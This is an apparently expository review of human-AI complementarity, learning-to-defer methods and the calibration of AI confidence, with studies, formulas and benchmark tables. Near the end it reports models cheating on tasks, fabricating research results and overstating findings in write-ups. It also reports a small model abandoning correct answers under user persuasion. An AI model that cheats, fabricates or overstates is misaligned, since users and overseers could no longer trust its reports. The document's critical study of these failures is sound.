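Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for a person and a model to be more accurate together than either is alone. If their shared answer stands whenever they agree, the joint decision differs from the model's only where they disagree and it sides with the person. It therefore beats the model if the person is right in more than half of those cases, and it beats the person if the model is right in more than half of the disagreements where the decision sides with the model. Both conditions must hold, and neither directly includes the accuracy of the person or the model.

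They checked the condition against seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a model's answer, and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the model alone. In one of these three, endoscopists judging video clips of lesions were 77% accurate alone and 80% accurate with the model, which was 73% accurate by itself.

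In a study of radiologists reading knee MRI scans, the radiologists gained little from a model's advice. They were 76% accurate alone and 77% accurate with advice from a simulated model that was 80% accurate. The radiologist and the model were both initially wrong in only 83 of 1,548 readings, so settling every disagreement correctly would have given an accuracy of about 95%. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 disagreements, and the model had been right in 238 of those 440.

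Campagner and colleagues describe such failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts fit that explanation poorly. In all four studies where the combination failed, clinicians often overrode the model, keeping their first answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements, but they did so in the wrong cases.

Steyvers and colleagues studied what an ideal combination could achieve. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks label 4,800 pictures blurred with noise, and modeled each party as assigning every possible label a score. Let $a_H$ and $a_M$ be the strength of the person's and the model's signal, meaning how far the correct label's score stands above the others on average, in standard deviations. Let $\rho_{HM}$ be the correlation between their scores once the correct label is taken into account. The accuracy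 of the ideal combination rises with

$$r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho_{HM}\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}$$

For two people the corresponding quantity is $r_{HH} = a_H\sqrt{2/(1+\rho_{HH})}$, and for two models it has the same form. A person and a model make a better pair than two people or two models when $r_{HM}$ is larger than both of the others. If people and models have equally strong signals, this requires only that a person and a model be less correlated with each other than two people are and than two models are. In the experiment, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

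Low correlation makes up for only a limited difference in ability. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the limit with correlations of 0.33 between a person and a model, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two models. Under the formula, a weaker model then needs at least 79% of the person's signal strength, and a weaker person needs at least 72% of the model's. A hospital would do better to pair two clinicians if the model is weaker than that, or two models if the clinician is.

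That is a stricter test than beating a single clinician or a single model. The ideal combination never does worse than the person alone, because

$$r_{HM}^2 - a_H^2 = \frac{(a_M - \rho_{HM}a_H)^2}{1-\rho_{HM}^2} \ge 0$$

and the same holds for the model. So when radiologists with advice do worse than the model, the fault lies in how they combine the two opinions. But the ideal combination uses the correlation between the parties, which researchers can estimate only from cases that both have judged and whose answers are known. A clinician looking at a model's output doesn't have that information.

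Calibrated confidence can't replace knowing whether a model errs where people err. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the more confident party. They prove that any such rule will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless it almost always follows the same party.

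Suppose a model gives pneumonia a 90% chance on each of 100 X-rays, and 90 of the patients have it. A clinician judges 12 of the 100 to be healthy, with 70% confidence, and all ten of the model's mistakes are among these 12. Both parties can be calibrated over all the cases they see. Yet the model is right about only two of these 12, and a rule of following the more confident party would favor the model every time. The rule is safe only when the more confident party is calibrated and gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because the other party's opinion can't change that probability. A person can therefore safely have the job of overriding only obvious errors.

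Using confidence to choose between a model's answer and people's may gain little in practice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions of knowledge, reading, reasoning and spotting deception. The model was wrong and the people's majority answer right on 8.9% of the questions, almost the same share as in the row of independent errors. Choosing between the two by calibrated confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and the rule could not find the questions where people would have helped.

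### Training a model to defer

A developer can instead train the model to recognize which cases to leave to the person. The ordinary abstention rule treats a reviewer as equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that when she isn't, the model may pass on cases it would have handled better than she does. For example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment would pass them to a doctor even if the doctor were worse at detecting them. Their method, learning to defer, trains the model to minimize the errors of the whole system, counting the model's loss on the cases it answers and the person's loss on the cases it passes on.

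Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. For a case $x$, the model should defer when

$$\max_y \Pr(y \mid x) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{person is right} \mid x)$$

Their training method adds one output, "defer", to the model's list of possible labels. Let $p_y$ be the probability it gives to the correct label and $p_{\text{defer}}$ the probability it gives to deferring. The loss on each training case is

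$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[\text{person was right}]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if she did not. Deferring earns credit only on cases she gets right. If her chance of being right on a case is $s$, the loss is lowest when "defer" has probability $s/(1+s)$ and each label has its true probability divided by $1+s$. Choosing the largest output then reproduces the rule above.

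A test of the method used small photographs and a simulated person who made mistakes at the rates of real annotators and was 95.2% accurate. The combined system was 96.3% accurate. The model answered about half the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. A rival method, which trained the model separately and then compared its confidence with an estimate of the person's, reached 95.1%, slightly below the person alone.

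Madras and colleagues used criminal records to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They simulated a judge who had information the model lacked, then made the judge unreliable by reversing 30% of her predictions about younger defendants. Although this left the judge less accurate than the model, the best results came from using both, with the model referring more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones to the judge. This supports the idea that a less accurate person can still be worth keeping, but it doesn't show how a real judge would behave if a program chose her cases.

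Training a model to defer puts less weight on the cases that the person already handles well, and one version of Mozannar and Sontag's method ignores them altogether. This pushes the model's mistakes towards the cases people get right, which is the pattern Lipton gave as a reason to keep supervision. Such a model may perform very well with its clinician but poorly without her, so a hospital that later removed her to save money could be worse off than if it had used an ordinary model.

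The developer also needs records of the person's decisions on cases with known answers. A model fitted to one clinician's weaknesses may work poorly for a colleague, although Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later extensions of the method that choose among several experts.

### Costs, reference groups and models that outperform people

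The table counts all mistakes equally. Suppose that the clinician's 90 separate errors are false alarms costing \$10 each, and the model's 90 are missed cases of pneumonia costing \$1,000 each. Full handover still leads to 100 errors, but it raises the cost of the separate errors from \$900 to \$90,000. When there are more than two possible answers, the model's errors can be more costly than the clinician's even if κ = 1. For a patient with tuberculosis, the clinician may diagnose pneumonia while the model reports a normal chest, and κ records only that both were wrong.

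The reply is to compare expected costs case by case instead of counting errors. If the model's expected cost is no higher than the clinician's in every case, handing the cases to the model doesn't raise the expected cost, however many errors each makes. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows this comparison because it gives the model's and the person's mistakes separate costs that can vary by case. Someone still has to set those costs, and patients and hospital managers may not agree on them.

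People also disagree with each other, so there is no single set of "human mistakes". Geirhos and colleagues found only fair consistency between people who classified the same images. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) looked at ten images from Steyvers and colleagues' data and found that people's confidence varied widely on almost all of them. Ten images is a small sample, but the problem doesn't depend on them. If two clinicians are each 90% accurate and share no errors, a model could make exactly the same mistakes as one and share none with the other.

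Averaging people's answers also complicates the comparison, because the group can be more accurate than its members. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, majority answers were 49.9% accurate and individual answers 43.5%. For a handover decision, it makes sense to compare the model with whoever would otherwise decide. For example, if a specialist reads the X-rays now, finding that the model errs where medical students do is no reason to trust it.

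It is harder to benefit from a person's judgment when the model is far more accurate than people are. Suppose the model is 99% accurate, the clinician is still 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 108 of the 1,000 cases, and she is right on nine of them. Unless she can pick out those nine, any rule that lets her overrule the model more than occasionally will increase errors. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a person should be involved at all if always following the model would serve her best. In Amin and colleagues' theory, if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them, the model alone eventually does best.

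Xu and colleagues' results give this objection some support. The researchers showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least certain. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, but the improvement came mainly on questions where the model's suggestion was right. Where it was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

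This objection has two limits. Some of the nine errors may be obvious to a person, and Peng and colleagues' exception for certainty lets her correct those without risking the other answers. The 99% is also the model's accuracy only on the cases used to test it. After a change of hospital or scanner, its accuracy may fall enough to make her second opinion useful again, as happened to the pneumonia classifier outside Guangzhou. Neither point justifies having her review every case in ordinary conditions, because most of the answers she overruled would be correct.

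### Human-like and predictable mistakes

A user can anticipate mistakes that no person would make. If a model fails on every image from one portable scanner, a clinician who reads those images without trouble can learn to disregard the model there. Human-like mistakes can also be unpredictable, because people often don't know where they themselves go wrong. A user's ability to predict the model's errors determines whether she can take advantage of a low κ, but κ measures only how similar those errors are to people's.

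In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn an arbitrary pattern of errors. Paid online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for no reward. With these payoffs, accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

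Workers did learn when Marvin failed. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first concluded that it failed only on small red ones, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out the full rule about halfway through the game. Workers scored higher when a single combination of features described the errors than when two did, and scores generally fell as the objects had more features. The researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

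*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people planned around errors that no human player would make. The researchers made an AI in a battle game fail under particular conditions, for instance whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the rule could lure enemies out of that quarter before switching the AI on.

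Real models rarely fail by such simple rules. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged from videos whether blood vessels were flowing or stalled, with advice from an AI assistant. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know what kinds of errors the assistant made or were unsure whether they knew. The researchers had tuned the assistant to do better on one kind of vessel for 33 of the users, but 21 of those 33 thought it erred equally often on both kinds.

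Such knowledge can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned about a model's reliability. Suppose a clinician knows where a model makes its 100 errors and corrects them all. An update cuts the errors to 60, but 40 of these are on patients the old version diagnosed correctly. If she still checks only the cases where the old version erred, her patients will receive 40 wrong diagnoses, up from none, even though the model is more accurate.

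## Tests of whether models know when they are wrong

A user who can't learn where a model fails has to rely on the confidence attached to each answer. Researchers measure this confidence in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same answer, so any test of a model's confidence also tests the method used to measure it.

### How researchers obtain a confidence figure

An image classifier computes a raw score for every possible label, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The simplest confidence figure is the highest of these class probabilities. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident by this measure, while a small network of 1990s design was not. Their correction, temperature scaling, divides each raw score $z_y$ by the same number $T$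 before the conversion:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives pneumonia a score of 4, tuberculosis 2 and a normal chest 1. The probability of pneumonia is 84% with $T=1$ and 63% with $T=2$. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the best logarithmic score on cases with known answers that were not used in training. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the labels, so the model is right as often as before. But a $T$ above 1 lowers the top probability on every case, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about children's X-rays and underconfident about adults'.

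A developer can also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The copies in this ensemble tend to agree on cases that resemble the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so averaging lowers the ensemble's confidence on unfamiliar cases.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Researchers combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers don't score low just for being long. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.71. This measures how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the answer is to be true. The same answer can be worded in many ways, and if the model splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital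 is Paris", each looks less certain than it should. Written reasoning makes an answer look more certain than it should. As Michael and colleagues point out, once a model's reasoning has named option C, the token "C" becomes very likely to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem of wording by showing a model its own answer and asking whether it was true or false. They used the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. These estimates improved when the model was first shown several of its other attempts at the question.

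Both methods need token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Anyone can instead ask a model to give its confidence as a percentage alongside its answer. The model generates this percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and the number tends to be round. In the test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five.

A user can also ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see how often the answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues refined this in 2023 with semantic entropy. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing, takes the share $p_k$ of the probability that falls in each group, and computes

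$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If ten equally weighted answers all mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A developer still needs cases with known answers to turn these values into probabilities. Comparing answers also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Probes use a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a question, instead of its text. A researcher records the hidden states for many questions, marks the model's answers right or wrong, and trains a small classifier to predict the mark from the numbers. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The estimates partly generalized to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated on them.

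The methods so far leave the model's answers as they are. A developer can instead train the model to state better confidence by putting a proper scoring rule into its reward. Suppose the model writes an answer and a confidence $c$, and receives $y-(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[(c-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

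The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence $c$ equal to $p$, its probability of being right. That expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model still gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward for accuracy alone is the same whatever confidence the model states.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Class or token probabilities | The model's probabilities | Almost none |
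| Temperature scaling | Raw scores, and cases with known answers | Almost none once $T$ is set |
| Ensemble | The means to train several copies | One full run per added copy |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Token probabilities | One short question |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few words |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text; some versions also use token probabilities | Several more answers, and a check of which ones match |
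| Probe | Hidden states, and cases with known answers | Almost none |
| Training with a scoring rule | The means to train the model, and cases with known answers | A few words |

The easiest method to use can be among the worst. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on 11 language models, mostly open ones that anyone can download. The table below gives some of their averages for PopQA, a set of factual questions. The last column is AUROC, a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random gives 0.5.

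| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Probe reading the question | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Probe reading the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 |

Rescaling, which here involved a shift as well as a division, lowered the calibration error but did not change discrimination. The probes had an advantage because Xia and colleagues trained and tested them on questions from the same collections. On easier science questions, stated percentages had an ECE of 0.15, the same as the probe that read the answer, but they were still worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

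### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested the confidence that 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, stated as percentages. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick favorable results, though they later changed some details, including how they scored one question set. The six sets covered true-or-false trivia, science, logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, reading comprehension from the SAT, the LifeEval lifespan questions described earlier, and a task in which models rated answers that the researchers supplied.

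On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That gap of nine points hides larger ones in both directions, as four of the models illustrate:

| Model | Logic puzzles: accuracy | Logic puzzles: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
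| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it got about a third right, than on the reading questions, where it got nearly all right. Michael and colleagues describe the puzzles as a hard set with an average accuracy of 58.6%, but four models scored above 95% and the other seven below 46%, so how hard the set is depends on the model. o3 was underconfident on both sets.

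The models' average confidence varied most on the supplied answers, about half of which were false. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% and o3 averaged 54%. The instructions described each answer as the model's own earlier answer, which may partly explain Sonnet 4's figure.

LifeEval gives a cleaner test of difficulty, because life tables give the true chance that a guess falls within a given margin. With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

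Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as the best achievable chance of success, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80%.

Part of the reasoning models' lead may come from memory, since the life tables are public. Using another model as a judge, the researchers found clear signs of specific table values in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Recalling the right table is a legitimate way to answer, but it is little evidence of how a model would do on questions that have no table. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence, because it showed almost no sign of using the tables and its ECE was 0.040, about half of GPT-4o's 0.085.

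Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people, who are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues attribute it largely to noise. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier, so the pattern can arise without any bias toward certainty. Model A in the earlier example is the extreme case. It gave 80% to everything, so it was overconfident by 60 points on the 200 hard questions and underconfident by 15 on the rest. The pattern is therefore a sign of weak discrimination. Because of it, the overall gap of nine points depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

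Noise is not a complete explanation, however. A model may be unable to detect that a trivia question is hard, but LifeEval states the margin in the question. A model that gives nearly the same confidence for a margin of one year as for 20 is failing to use information it has.

### Results for newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter were about physical situations, a quarter needed precise arithmetic, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability.

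The headline finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, rests on a very small difference in Brier scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 76.0%, but Opus ranked first on the Brier score. Both scores round to 0.103, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation from one run to the next. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is poorly suited to separating calibration from accuracy.

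A better comparison uses each model's accuracy as its own baseline. If Opus had given its overall accuracy of 76% as its confidence on every question, its Brier score would have been 0.182. The confidence levels it actually gave reduced that score by 44%. For Gemini, the baseline is 0.143 and the reduction is 28%. Opus's confidence was therefore a better guide to which answers to believe, and the claim holds up better than the near-tie suggests. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than if it had given its overall accuracy of 69% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than its own baseline. Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time, and nearly all its confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%.

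One volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, half of what constant confidence would have given. This is respectable compared with the best models, but one person's score is weak evidence of how models compare with people in general.

Radiologists still outscored all 16 models on RadLE 2.0, a test of medical images that takes confidence into account. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the test, which a laboratory at Ashoka University in India built from 200 cases. Models could decline to answer or rate their confidence from 0 to 4. A high-confidence diagnosis earned full points if correct and lost as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 989 points out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored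 758. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often.

The scoring has a flaw if the lower confidence levels are also symmetrical, adding $k$ points for a right diagnosis and subtracting $k$ for a wrong one. A diagnosis with a chance $p$ of being right would then earn $k(2p-1)$ points on average, so the best policy would be to claim the highest confidence whenever $p$ is above 50% and to decline otherwise. Such a score would show whether a model can tell if its diagnosis is more likely right than wrong, but a model that honestly reported 60% confidence would earn fewer points on average than if it had claimed the highest confidence.

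Low rates of false answers in more recent models also depend on declining at the right times. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a 4.2% rate for a Google model on AA-Omniscience, a factual test. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the model did not achieve it by refusing nearly everything. Rates vary widely with the task. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 30% of cases with web search and 60% without it, in a test of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The two results come from different models, so they don't measure progress, and neither shows how far a user can trust a percentage that a model attaches to its answer.

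### Rewording, persuasion and long answers

The usual measures can't distinguish a model that assesses its answer from one that assesses only the question. Xia and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated confidence scores that equaled each question's difficulty and ignored the answer. The scores would be the same for "Paris" and "Lyon" as answers to the same question, yet they had an excellent-looking ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83.

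They then checked whether real methods behave like this. For each question they collected ten answers from the same model, sorted them by meaning, and compared the confidence figures. The percentages the model stated differed by only three to seven points more between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave a larger gap, of 18 to 25 points. Nearly all the methods gave steady figures when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the rewordings were mild, such as "provide an answer to the question" in place of "answer the question".

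Confidence that ignores the answer is useful for some purposes. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that one particular answer is right from the chance that the model gets the question right when it tries. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, 60% is the correct figure for the second purpose, even though each attempt is simply right or wrong. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

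$$1-(1-0.6)^k$$

or 97% for four tries. Yang and colleagues used a probe to predict success within 64 tries at competition mathematics. For one small model, the probe's mean squared error was 0.013. Knowing for certain whether a single attempt had succeeded gave an error of 0.154, because many problems that the model failed once were within its reach. A developer deciding where to spend computing time wants this kind of confidence, while a clinician with one diagnosis in front of her wants the other kind.

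A model's confidence can become a worse guide to its accuracy during a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, factual questions and then sent messages meant to persuade it to abandon its answers. Calibration error rose from 6% to 26% on one set of questions, from 7% to 22% on a second and from 24% to 35% on a third. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

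These figures came from token probabilities, which are especially easy to sway because a user who suggests an answer makes its words more likely to appear in the reply, whether or not they are true. But the percentages that models stated also got worse, and their error rose from 22% to 42% on the first set. On that set, a probe trained on such conversations cut the second-turn error to 2%. The Brier score over whole conversations improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, however, which suggests that the probe corrected the general level of confidence more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, and larger ones may be less affected by users' suggestions.

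Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a reader can't tell from a single confidence score which sentences to check. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer into short factual claims and gives each claim its own confidence score. For GPT-4o, the calibration error was 0.006 on trivia and 0.412 on questions built around false premises and common misconceptions.

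The two calibration errors are hard to compare because the method changed along with the questions. On trivia, confidence was the share of repeated answers that contained the claim, while on the second set it was the model's own stated certainty. The method with the tiny error on trivia also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than plain token probabilities did (an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.77) and had a worse Brier score. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the failure on false premises to GPT-4o confidently repeating misconceptions. But they also report that, as the least confident answers are dropped, the error rate among the rest averages only 0.002. That would mean that nearly every answer counted as correct and that confidence was too low. The result shows that good calibration on trivia can disappear on another kind of question, but it is unclear whether the model was overconfident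 or underconfident there.

### Predicting success before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a model that reasons first can solve the task before predicting whether it will succeed.

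In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid \$1 for a working program and cost \$1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. The models could see their past results and learn from them.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most offers at first but only about half by the fifth offer, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned about nothing. Sonnet had some ability to rank the tasks from the start, and lower confidence led it to use that ability. It did not get better at telling good offers from bad ones, and rejecting offers at random wouldn't have helped, since the average offer was worth zero. All the models chose roughly sensibly given the chances of success they stated, so their losses came mainly from overstating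 those chances.

The third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which a model has to fix a fault in real software over as many as 70 steps. After each step, Barkan and colleagues asked the model for a new estimate of its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would complete. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although they had done better on LifeEval. This may be because a model can work out a lifespan probability from known statistics, but no such statistics exist for its chance of fixing a particular fault.

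Later models do much longer tasks and report their results in prose, so users have to judge the models' confidence from their claims. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and the models' write-ups overstated their findings.

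In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), models also misjudged the standard their work had to meet. They spent six days on the research questions behind two unpublished papers and completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Poor judgment about what counts as publishable was one of five recurring faults. Two research questions are too few to show how common this fault is.

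A model can overstate its results without having misjudged them. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, quotes documentation in which OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A model that invents a result may have enough information to tell that the experiment failed. In that case, better calibration wouldn't prevent the fabrication, because the fault lies in what the model reports.

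Such behavior also makes ability hard to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted detected cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considered neither figure a sound measurement. A user who accepts a model's claim that a task is done is, in effect, counting cheating as success.

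### From test questions to a user's own cases

If a model has an ECE of 0.03 on a test, that figure holds for the test's questions and format, and a hospital's cases will differ. LifeEval gives an idea of how much that can matter. The same models answered the same kind of question, with only the margin and the person's age and sex varied, and their average error went from 25 points of overconfidence at the narrowest margin to 12 points of underconfidence at the widest. People tend to consult a model about questions they can't answer themselves, so their questions may well be harder than the test's.

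Training a model to judge itself doesn't ensure that it knows when it is wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual multiple-choice question right. The predictions tracked the models' true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer. Such predictions still help when a model's answers vary, but they miss the errors it would repeat every time, which matter most to a user who trusts it.

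The hospital can check the model on its own patients once it knows their true diagnoses, but it needs many patients to do so. If the model's answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, the share correct in a sample of 100 such answers will usually fall between 84% and 96%, so a model that is right only 85% of the time at that confidence would often pass. With 1,000 such answers, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. The hospital would need a sample that large for each group it wants to check separately, and it would have to repeat the work after an update to the model.

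## Tests that compare the mistakes of models and people

Researchers can test a model's confidence with only the model and an answer key, but to test whether it errs where people do, they also need people to answer the same questions. The questions must be hard enough that both the model and the people get some wrong. Many of these tests use pictures, which people can label quickly. The usual measure is error consistency, κ, which is 1 when the model and people err on exactly the same questions and 0 when their errors are independent.

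### Altered pictures

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks, which classify images using small learned filters. All 16 networks were trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labeled photographs. People and networks both label ordinary photographs with about 96% accuracy, which leaves few errors to compare, so the main tests used altered pictures. These were line drawings, black silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 labels, such as "dog" or "chair".

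The networks made mistakes similar to each other's but mostly unlike people's. On cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Agreement between networks and people was also close to chance on line drawings, though it was higher on silhouettes. In all three experiments, networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. CORnet-S, which its designers modeled on the primate visual system, agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did. Its κ was 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50. AlexNet, a network from 2012, had a κ of 0.08 with people.

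In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 52 models, 90 people and 17 kinds of distortion. The models now included vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most distortions. People again saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

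More accurate models made errors more like people's on only some of the distortions. On 12 of the 17, including rotation, low contrast and false colors, models were more accurate than people, but the more accurate models had no higher κ with people. On the remaining five (sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. CLIP came closest to people overall. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people across the 17 distortions but had a low κ with them.

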